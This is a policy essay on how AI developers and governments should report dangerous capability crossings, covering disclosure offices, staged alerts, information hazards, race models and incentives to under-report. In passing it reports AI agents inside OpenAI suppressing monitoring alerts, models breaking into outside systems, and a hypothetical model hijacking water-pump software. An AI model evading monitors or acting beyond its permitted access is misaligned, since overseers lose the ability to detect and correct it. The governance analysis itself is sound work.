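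It is harder to decide where to put the open office. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) chose the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, mainly because it already collected test results under an order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The bureau also administers export controls, which the government used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models for 19 days. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying officials were reacting to a narrow way around the model's safeguards. A developer with an early and uncertain warning might now hesitate to send it to that bureau.

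The longer proposal also considered CISA, the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI now looks like the best choice because it tests models and doesn't regulate. But it belongs to the same department as the export-control bureau, so developers would want a legal guarantee that it wouldn't pass on their reports for enforcement.

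### The US order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created two arrangements, one for software flaws and one for advanced models, but neither is the clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues had in mind.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and willing companies. The clearinghouse finds and checks software flaws and coordinates the patches. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, 12 days after the deadline. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that officials built its intake system with Carnegie Mellon University and plan to search for flaws with models including Anthropic's Mythos. The White House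 (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws.

A 2015 law gives companies that share information about cyber threats some legal protection. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that Congress had authorised the core protections only until 30 September.

The order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for a decision while still building the model. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order also told CISA to help organisations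 such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to these models for their own defence, where appropriate.

The 30 days run back from the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer, though press reports often shorten this to 30 days before release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer two days. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release and doesn't require a developer to report anything.

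Officials have kept the rest secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that the administration was completing the detailed rules without publishing them. Forlini (2026) reported that companies reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August, and Fortune (2026) reported that those that attended agreed to the arrangement. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, which Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) describes. The rules were still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

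A government has some reason to keep its test results secret, and perhaps the tests too, but a much weaker reason to hide the threshold, because a developer that doesn't know where it is can't tell when to report. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends secrecy on the grounds that nobody yet has a reliable safety test to publish, and that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long included public limits for encryption and computer chips while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

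Published limits do encourage companies to stay just below them. Nvidia designed chips for China to fit under the 2022 US export limits. Publishing a rough threshold and keeping a more precise one secret would reduce this problem, and developers would at least know when to ask.

### CAISI, the UK institute and the EU AI Office

The three best-known government bodies for advanced AI do quite different jobs, and none of them is a full clearinghouse.

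| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main job** | Tests models for security risks | Tests models, does research and exchanges information | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| **Access to models** | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The Commission can demand information and access |
| **Reports it receives** | What developers volunteer | What developers volunteer | Serious incidents, and risk reports when a model goes on sale |
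| **Power to stop a model** | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it in the EU |

CAISI probably sees dangerous capabilities earliest. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it test models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. When the agreements were signed, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. A government that runs its own tests depends less on a developer's decision to report, though the developer still decides which model to hand over and when.

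The EU has the strongest legal powers, but it often learns of a capability later, because a developer doesn't have to give the AI Office a risk report until it puts the model on the European market. The AI Act partly makes up for this by letting a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The Office would have to rely on national governments for most secret intelligence about weapons. A UK tester who found the same capability might have better access to that intelligence, but couldn't order the developer to do anything.

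### A biological report, hour by hour

This example assumes that Congress has adopted the coordinated disclosure plan and made CAISI the coordinator. The times are invented, and the offices broadly follow the proposal. At nine on a Tuesday morning, an American developer reports that an unreleased model has passed its early-warning threshold for biology. With the model's help, people with basic laboratory training planned work that normally needs a specialist. About 400 employees can use the model.

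| Time | Responsible office | Action | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Developer | Sends the form without the biological details | Lawyers worry that sharing the result breaks export-control law |
| Hour 1 | CAISI | A duty officer acknowledges the report | Nobody is on duty |
| Hour 4 | CAISI | Rates the case Attend and asks the developer to limit internal access | Staff can't judge the biology |
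| Hour 8 | HHS | Calls in specialists from Homeland Security and the Pentagon | HHS and the Pentagon each expect the other to lead |
| Hour 24 | HHS and the developer | Discuss the details in a secure room | The developer's experts have no clearances |
| Hour 72 | CAISI and HHS | Read the test records and repeat part of the test | The result is ambiguous, and laboratory checks would take weeks |
| Day 5 | HHS and the National Security Council | Ask the developer to delay release and DNA companies to improve screening | Officials may have no power to insist |
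| Day 7 | CAISI | Tells the developer what officials decided and why | The explanation is classified |
| Day 30 | HHS | Reviews progress and sets the next review | Officials close the case because this one model is now safe |

The confusion at hour 8 could easily happen. O'Brien and colleagues name HHS as the lead for biology in one part of their paper but write "DoD/HHS" in their worked example, which leaves the choice open. In an emergency, that ambiguity can delay the response more than having a single, slightly unsuitable lead would.

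The delay at hour 24 is probably the most serious. Government specialists may know that a hostile group is stuck on exactly the step the model makes easier. That would justify raising the rating to Act, but they couldn't explain why to the people who understand the model. Hersman suggests keeping a core of cleared experts ready, giving others one-time briefings when necessary, and preparing less classified versions of important documents. A government has to arrange all this months beforehand because clearing private-sector staff is slow.

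On day 30, officials would still need to watch the capability as well as the model. If another developer is likely to match that capability within six to twelve months, HHS has roughly that long to get better DNA screening into use, even if the first developer has behaved well.

Under the arrangements known in late November 2026, no office is responsible for most of these steps. The state laws wouldn't clearly require a prompt report. Gold Eagle handles software flaws, and the NSA's threshold measures hacking ability, so the June order doesn't cover a biological result. The developer could tell CAISI voluntarily, particularly if it already has a testing agreement, but the order doesn't specify who at CAISI should call HHS, or how soon.

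## What to disclose, to whom and how soon

A developer that notifies CAISI still has to decide how much to disclose, and so does CAISI when it notifies anyone else, because many of the people who could act on a warning could also misuse it.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests an unreleased model in a sealed environment on Monday 1 March 2027. Without human help, the model combines two previously unknown flaws to take control of a copy of the software that runs pumps at water plants. It never connects to a real plant, but it succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts, which crosses the developer's cyber red line. One manufacturer makes the software, and about 900 water companies in 30 countries use it. A second team confirms the result on Thursday, and the manufacturer expects to finish a patch by 29 March.

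### Speed and accuracy

The developer has good reasons to wait. On Monday evening it can't be sure that the flaws exist in the real product, because its own copy may differ. A mistaken alert could lead 900 water companies to run their pumps by hand for no reason, and writing any alert would occupy the engineers who should be checking the result. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a deadline based on the assumption that the developer has already found the root cause will lead to "premature and unreliable reports" or overburden the people reporting.

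But somebody else could find the same flaws that week, and nobody can start on a patch until the manufacturer knows about them. OpenAI left a flaw in the Medicare portal open for weeks while it gathered facts.

How sure a developer should be before it sends an alert depends on who will receive it. Let p be the probability that the crossing is real, F the cost of a false alarm and L the extra cost of warning people late about a real crossing. Sending the alert now is better than waiting when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, or in other words when

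**p > F ÷ (F + L)**

Suppose a late warning does 180 points of harm. A false alarm to the national authority wastes a few officials' time and does 20, so the developer should report once the probability of a crossing passes 10%. A false alarm to a rival government might do 300, so the threshold for telling a rival is about 63%. In the earlier example of error rates, 27% of single positive tests were true crossings, as were 87% of results that were positive on two tests. On these figures, the developer should tell its own government on Monday, after one positive test, and that government should wait for Thursday's confirmation before telling a rival.

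Staged reports allow a developer to be fast at first and accurate later:

| Report | Due after first suspicion | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 hours (2 March) | Type of crossing, time, whether the developer has contained it, how sure it is, a phone number |
| Update | 7 days (8 March) | Affected systems, results of a second test, corrections to the alert |
| Full account | 60 days (30 April) | Root cause, method, missed warnings, changes the developer has made |

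Only the last report has to give a cause, so the Forum's objection is a weak argument against the first two. China's four-hour rule and the EU's Code already separate a first notice from a full account. New York's 72-hour deadline is probably workable too, since the developer only has to file a short statement.

Early mistakes still do harm when information is released in stages, because people tend to remember the first version they hear. If the alert wrongly named a second manufacturer, some customers would keep avoiding that manufacturer's products after the correction. An alert should therefore contain only what staff have observed, with a rough probability and no guesses about the cause. Any correction has to go to everyone who received the original.

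### Dangerous knowledge

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading *true* information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Several of the kinds he described apply to the water-plant report:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific details, here the working attack on the pump software.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Here it is that an AI model can find and combine flaws of this kind.
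- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something already known. Everyone knows that water plants run on software, but a warning about them tells an attacker where to look first.

The idea hazard is the least obvious, because the fact that something is possible seems to reveal so little. Suppose a foreign laboratory thinks a certain training approach has a 20% chance of producing a model with these skills. The work would cost $1 billion and success would be worth $4 billion, so the expected payoff is $0.8 billion, less than the cost, and the laboratory doesn't pursue it. Then it hears that another developer has built such a model. It raises its estimate to 50%, which raises the expected payoff to $2 billion, and it starts the project, although nobody has leaked any code. Bostrom mentions the nuclear bomb as a case where a demonstration alone could encourage others to try to build one.

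Disclosure encourages rivals much less when they already expect success. After OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might have reached its Critical level for hacking, well-informed laboratories had little reason to doubt that such models were possible, so a similar report from another developer in 2027 would give them little new encouragement. The first report of a comparable ability in biology would be riskier.

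Trying to hide a capability can also make things worse. An adversary who discovers the attempt may conclude that the secret is valuable and put more effort into finding it. (Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.)

Some defenders need details. The manufacturer can't repair the pump software without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. A water company doesn't need to know, because its sensible precaution is to block remote access to the pumps whatever the flaws are. A useful test for any detail is whether it would change what the recipient does. But people who receive a warning without evidence may ignore it, especially if the precaution is expensive. It helps if an official who has seen the evidence will vouch for the warning.

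### Trade secrets and model security

A competitor could learn a good deal from an honest safety report, so *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed sending different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive information about development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, training data and computing power. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would go to governments, other developers and independent experts. Rival developers would therefore learn that a model had broken into pump software, but not how its developer had trained it.

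Kolt and colleagues suggest that a developer should receive reports from others only if it contributes its own. They also suggest that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments if they take part in good faith. Both ideas address the fear that an honest company will expose its weaknesses while its competitors stay quiet.

The plan protects trade secrets fairly well, but its categories overlap. For example, a new technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and part of how the developer built the model, and Kolt and colleagues do not settle who should see it.

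The proposal by Kolt and colleagues protects dangerous knowledge less well than trade secrets. Under their list for biology, only governments would learn which papers a model was trained on, but other developers and outside experts would see the results of tests on whether it can identify the most hazardous and accessible agents or help make one. Those results would be much more useful to a terrorist than the list of papers, which would probably matter more to a competitor. Kolt and colleagues recognise the hazard and suggest that developers might send the most dangerous findings to only some government agencies. The same caution should apply to sharing them with companies and universities.

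There is a serious argument for giving governments nearly everything. Aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and Kolt and colleagues argue that officials can't judge an AI model's risks for themselves without comparable access. But the cybersecurity information that Kolt and colleagues list includes known vulnerabilities in the developer's software and the physical locations of its data centres. Anyone who stole that information would find it easier to steal the model. Officials could inspect the most sensitive items at the developer's offices without taking copies, and an urgent report doesn't need to include them.

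Removing the developer's name offers limited protection. Kolt and colleagues would remove it from reports to other companies and outside experts, but not from reports to governments. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so a company that received an anonymous report there would have only five possible senders to choose from. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the description of a test may also identify the sender.

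### Candour and public accountability

Companies will be franker in private. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets members use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their safeguards, and the Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear penalties or a competitive disadvantage. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) and had used them to make their models safer. That is encouraging, but it is the Forum's own assessment and includes no figures. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had found that the details of how companies used the agreement were unclear.

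The Forum also warns that a sharing scheme may trigger reporting duties by accident. Suppose a law required developers to report a crossing within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. If an engineer told colleagues at other companies that the water-plant result looked real, a regulator could later use that message to show that the 72 hours had already begun. Lawyers at every company would then tell engineers to share nothing until they had confirmed a result, and the early warnings would stop. The companies that received the message might also wonder whether they had to report it.

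Legislators could attach the duty to report to the crossing itself, so that telling a competitor would not change when the report is due. A company that heard of another's crossing would have to report only if it found the same thing in its own model. Any protection for messages between developers should cover the message but not the facts in it, because otherwise a developer could withhold a crossing from the authorities by mentioning it to its rivals.

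Confidentiality can easily last longer than the danger. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe schemes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that could help with biological or other weapons. Participants must sign secrecy agreements, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Private channels can also fail without anyone noticing. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

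Barton-Cooper and Gleave work in AI safety and have had frustrating dealings with developers, so their account gives only one side. Still, they propose a reasonable remedy: an independent clearinghouse that would handle jailbreaks much as coordinators already handle software flaws, telling every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also regularly publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long they took to fix. Anthropic's separate scheme for cyber jailbreaks already lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing.

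Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital about early access to models with hacking skills, recommend being open about how access is granted while keeping the security flaws secret. Developers alone now decide who gets early access. If they don't publish their rules, organisations that miss out can't tell whether the developer judged them to be at low risk or had no relationship with them. A government that warned some water companies before others would leave the others with the same doubt.

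Officials have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. Bostrom quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz arguing that people with access to secrets gain status from that access, and so tend to see publication as a threat. The simplest safeguard is to set an end date for the secrecy. In the water-plant case, the developer and the authority could publish a summary on the day the patch comes out, and anyone who wanted a longer delay would have to give a reason and a new date.

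### Warning a rival state

China's water plants may use the same pump software as America's. An American warning would help protect them, but it would also reveal something to Beijing about how capable an American developer's AI had become.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such knowledge affects a race. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

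If the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. A laggard that lets the leader win can expect (1 − e) × s. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then about what it can expect from winning. The two are equal when

**s = Δ ÷ e**

This is the most safety the leader can maintain, up to a limit of 1. With maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can take half of all possible precautions, and one that is 0.1 ahead can take only a tenth.

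If each team knows only its own ability, a strong team can afford to be careful because it will probably win anyway. Weak teams gamble, but a weak team wins only when the others are weaker still. With two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum ability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
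| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, telling a rival about your abilities doubles the risk when ability matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 3). When ability matters less and the teams are not bitter enemies, telling the rival lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. They also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

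Research involves luck, so it is unrealistic to assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. In its model, a state that leads by k points wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−mk)), where e is here the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning when m is 2, and 98% when m is 20.

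Revealing abilities then leads states to compete less if they find they are far apart, but to cut corners to get ahead if they find they are close. The first effect is larger, and openness is safer, when a lead is not very decisive. The second can outweigh it when even a small lead almost guarantees victory. With high enmity (0.9) and a maximum ability of 1.44, the balance changes when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, reaches about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning.

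Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In October 1957, the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, and the United States, which had given its own satellite programme low priority, launched a satellite within four months. The missile race shows how uncertainty can do harm. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. The case fits the theory loosely, since a false boast caused some of the harm, but it suggests that a vague notification may be more dangerous than a precise one because it leaves a rival to imagine the worst.

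The size of the gap that should reassure a laggard also depends on how hostile the two sides are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Between bitter enemies, a large gap may not reassure either side. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raised the risk when enmity was high.

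The two race models don't settle whether to send the water-plant warning, because both leave out three things that matter for it. They contain no idea hazard, since learning about the leader's ability doesn't help the laggard copy it. They include no defenders who could use the time to prepare. They also assume that everyone already knows how dangerous the technology is. In reality, news of a crossing or an accident might give a rival reason to slow down by persuading it that its own similar model is riskier than it thought.

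The models are more useful as a guide to wording. Details that let a rival calculate the gap between itself and the developer, such as a success rate or a date in the training schedule, could intensify a close race, and a water company doesn't need them. Withholding them achieves little if the developer is about to release its AI model, because the rival will soon be able to measure the gap anyway.

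A leader could also offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. For a cyber crossing, the leader might share tools that find and repair flaws. It would need to choose these carefully, because attackers could use them too.

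### Five recipients of one report

The table shows what each recipient would get in the water-plant case. The manufacturer hears on Monday, because it can check the flaws itself. Other developers and foreign governments hear after the second test, and the public hears after the patch comes out.

| Field | National authority | Other developers | Affected party (manufacturer) | Foreign governments | Public |
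|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of crossing** | Cyber red line, in a test | Cyber red line, in a test | A model found two serious flaws | Cyber red line, in a test | Cyber red line, in a test |
| **Time** | All dates | Month of the test | Date of the test | Date the patch is due | All dates |
| **Containment** | Test stayed sealed; who can use the model | Test stayed sealed | No real plant attacked | Test stayed sealed; model unreleased | Test stayed sealed |
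| **Affected systems** | Product and versions | Industrial control software | Product and versions | Water-plant software; product name with the patch | Product and versions |
| **Evaluation evidence** | Success rate, logs, second team's results | Outline of the test | Proof that the flaws are real | A second team confirmed the result | Summary |
| **Method** | Shown in person, no copy | Signs to watch for | Both flaws and how to reproduce them | Withheld | Withheld |
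| **Model details** | Name and safeguards | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Name |

The national authority gets nearly everything except the model's architecture, its training data and the location of its weights. It doesn't need these to respond to the crossing, and a thief could use them. It sees the working attack but doesn't keep a copy, because a thief could use that too.

Other developers need enough detail to test their own models and to recognise similar behaviour in their logs. A notice to them can leave out the exact dates and success rate, which would show them how close they were to the leader; the raw logs, which contain the attack; and model details, which are trade secrets. It can also leave out the product's name, because they don't make pumps and sharing it would only add several companies' staff to the people who could leak it.

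Only the manufacturer needs the full method. Knowing that a model found the flaws also gives the manufacturer a reason to fix them quickly, because other models may soon find them too. Details of the red line, the model's design or its success rate would not help with the repair.

The difficult decision is whether to tell foreign governments the product's name. A hostile agency that knew the name could start searching the right product for the flaw three weeks before the patch. If the agency is told only "water-plant software", and fifty products run the world's water plants, it has fifty to search. Governments could still use this vaguer warning to ask their water companies to block remote access. The 900 water companies should get the same warning at the same time, because some belong to governments and others would tell theirs. The method should be withheld because it would allow an attack,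 and the detailed test results and model details should be withheld because they would help a rival measure the gap.

The public gets the date of every step, so that journalists and legislators can see how long each one took. It also gets the model's name, because customers may soon be using it. The method stays secret even after the patch is released, since some water companies will take months to install the patch. Raw test records also stay secret because they could reveal the method, and so do details of the model's training, which are a trade secret.

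A biological crossing would need a different table. No patch would make the method safe to publish, so it should probably go only to a few cleared specialists. The authority could announce only that a developer had reached a biological threshold, then review every 90 days whether it could safely release more details.

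## Why companies under-report and what corrects it

If the developer in the water-plant case had kept quiet, the manufacturer, the water companies and the governments could not have known about the test. Gomez and her co-authors call this problem *detection asymmetry* in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. For most kinds of AI incident, nearly everyone who can see the danger before it does harm works for the developer, and the developer has the least reason to report it. They argue that this supports mandatory reporting.

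Outsiders have almost no way to learn of a dangerous capability found in a sealed test unless the developer tells them. A break-in has a victim who might notice it, but the cases of 2026 suggest that most victims don't. Of the four victims whose knowledge is on record, only Hugging Face noticed before the developer got in touch, and it couldn't tell who had attacked it. This sample is tiny. It also leaves out any break-in that nobody has noticed yet, so the true share of victims who notice is probably lower.

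### What a report costs

In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed AI incidents at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an AI governance conference held that year in London. The session's rules forbid revealing who said what. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records ideas that had notable support there, but not necessarily consensus. Participants said that disclosing an incident can damage a company's reputation, expose it to legal liability and draw attention from regulators.

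Two more drawbacks of reporting are easier to quantify. A report can delay a product, as when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days. It can also start an expensive investigation. OpenAI is spending $500,000 a day on its review of old tests, which would total $50 million over 100 days.

Liability became a much more concrete risk on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He is asking the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. No court has ruled on the allegations.

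The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure, in October, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer to publish nothing. But saying too little can also count against a company. Bonta attacks OpenAI for answering his subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

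### The decision in symbols

Imagine a company that cares only about money. Reporting a crossing costs it C. If it stays silent, there is a probability q that someone finds out, and the company then loses L in total. It reports when

**C < q × L**

With C = $50 million and q = 0.3, L has to exceed about $167 million before reporting pays.

A maximum fine of $1 million, as in California, barely affects this. It adds $0.3 million to the expected cost of silence, and even if discovery were certain, the fine would be far less than $50 million. But with a maximum of 3% of turnover, as in the EU, a company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined $1.5 billion. That adds $450 million to the expected cost of silence, and the company should report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 3.3%.

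L also includes lost customers, lawsuits and staff departures. A company that expected to lose $300 million in these ways would report even if the fine were only $1 million. For many crossings, these losses are the only pressure to report, because no law requires it. OpenAI faces more than 30 lawsuits over the school shooting in Canada, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

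C also varies. It was probably much lower for OpenAI's announcement about Astra than for its notice about the Medicare portal, because news of a model's hacking skill also advertises the model. C could even be negative for such an announcement.

Doubling q has the same effect on the formula as doubling L, but the fine is the only part of L that a government sets, and it may be a small part. Suppose the fine is $1 million and the company's other losses would be $150 million. At q = 0.3, the expected cost of silence is $45.3 million, just too low to make the company report. Doubling the fine raises that cost to $45.6 million, while doubling q raises it to $90.6 million because a higher chance of discovery makes every kind of loss more likely.

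Discovery is also valuable in itself. If a company stays silent about a crossing and is never caught, even a large fine brings in no money and gives officials no warning. If an inspector or employee reveals the crossing, officials get the warning and can collect the fine.

### Safe harbours and confidential reports

Large fines can even discourage reporting if they punish the crossing itself. Suppose the company pays a penalty P for the crossing whether it reports it or someone else finds out. It now reports when C + P is less than q × (L + P). The penalty makes reporting less attractive because the company pays P for certain if it reports, but only with probability q if it doesn't.

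A *safe harbour* reverses this by cancelling or reducing the penalty for a company that reports in good faith. With C and q as before and a penalty of $100 million, the figures are:

| Rule | Other losses (L) needed before reporting pays |
|---|---|
| No penalty for the crossing | $167 million |
| Penalty whether or not the company reports | $400 million |
| Penalty only if the company stays silent | $67 million |

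Aviation similarly separates learning from punishment. Under Annex 13 of the international civil aviation convention, investigators examine near misses as well as accidents, without assigning blame. Gomez and her co-authors cite Annex 13 as a precedent. When they reviewed the rules in April 2026, they found no binding AI framework that required companies to report near misses.

The comparison with aviation has limits. An airline can't hide a crash, so aviation investigators often start with an event that is already public, while an AI authority may depend on the developer to learn that anything happened. No-blame rules also suit honest mistakes better than commercial decisions. They should reassure an engineer who misreads a log that reporting the mistake is safe, without letting a company that knowingly turns off monitoring to finish a test sooner escape a penalty by reporting it. A sensible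 safe harbour would therefore cover only prompt, complete reports and exclude knowing risk-taking and the destruction of records.

A promise of leniency for companies that report would also have to bind enough of the people who can punish them. Reuters reports that several state attorneys general are investigating break-ins by OpenAI's models. A promise from one attorney general would do little to prevent action by the others or private lawsuits. Only Congress could offer much protection across all the states, and it might reasonably refuse to take away victims' right to compensation.

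Confidential reporting reduces C without cancelling anyone's rights, because customers don't leave over an incident they haven't heard of. It also reduces public pressure for the same reason, so a confidential scheme needs an authority that will act. The Athens participants pointed out that without enforcement, a reporting rule only gets incidents documented faster. They left open whether a report should trigger automatic consequences or only be recorded. For a company, that choice accounts for a large part of C, since an automatic pause could cost far more than an investigation.

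### Employees who speak up

Employees may be the only people who know that their company has ignored a crossing, so protecting them is probably one of the cheapest ways to raise q. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 also cover property damage from a stolen model, which the law's reporting rule does not.

The Athens participants wanted protection to cover *hazards*, meaning harms that staff foresee but that haven't happened. This matters a great deal for early-warning thresholds, because anyone who reports that a model has crossed one is reporting a harm that hasn't happened yet. They also proposed that secrecy agreements should be void when a company uses them to stop such reports to the authorities, and that companies should give worried staff a way to report concerns without going through their managers.

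In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that is true, the dismissals have made unreported crossings less likely to be discovered, whatever the reason for the firings.

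A law that protects employees who report to a public authority doesn't necessarily protect those who talk to an evaluator. Legislators could close this gap by extending the same protection to conversations with evaluators the authority has approved.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company can find a crossing that the company has missed or hidden. Suppose they have a 40% chance of doing so, independent of the existing 30% chance that somebody else will. The chance that the crossing is found then rises from 30% to 58% (1 − 0.7 × 0.6), and the loss needed to make reporting financially worthwhile falls from $167 million to $86 million.

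In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced the first arrangements.

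| Evaluator | Developer | Access or subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with office space, company hardware and internal systems | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Does other business with Anthropic |
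| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer; six staff for four months | OpenAI selects the employees it can talk to |
| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training by reward | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
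| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The best terms are METR's with Anthropic. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, and that METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both developers were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

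Even METR can't see customer data, the design of Anthropic's models or legally privileged documents. Without customer data, it would struggle to find forbidden uses. The exception for privileged documents is reasonable, but a company that had its lawyers investigate a crossing might be able to withhold much of the record from an evaluator.

OpenAI's arrangements are considerably weaker than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious complaint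 about management would be unwise to use that route. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

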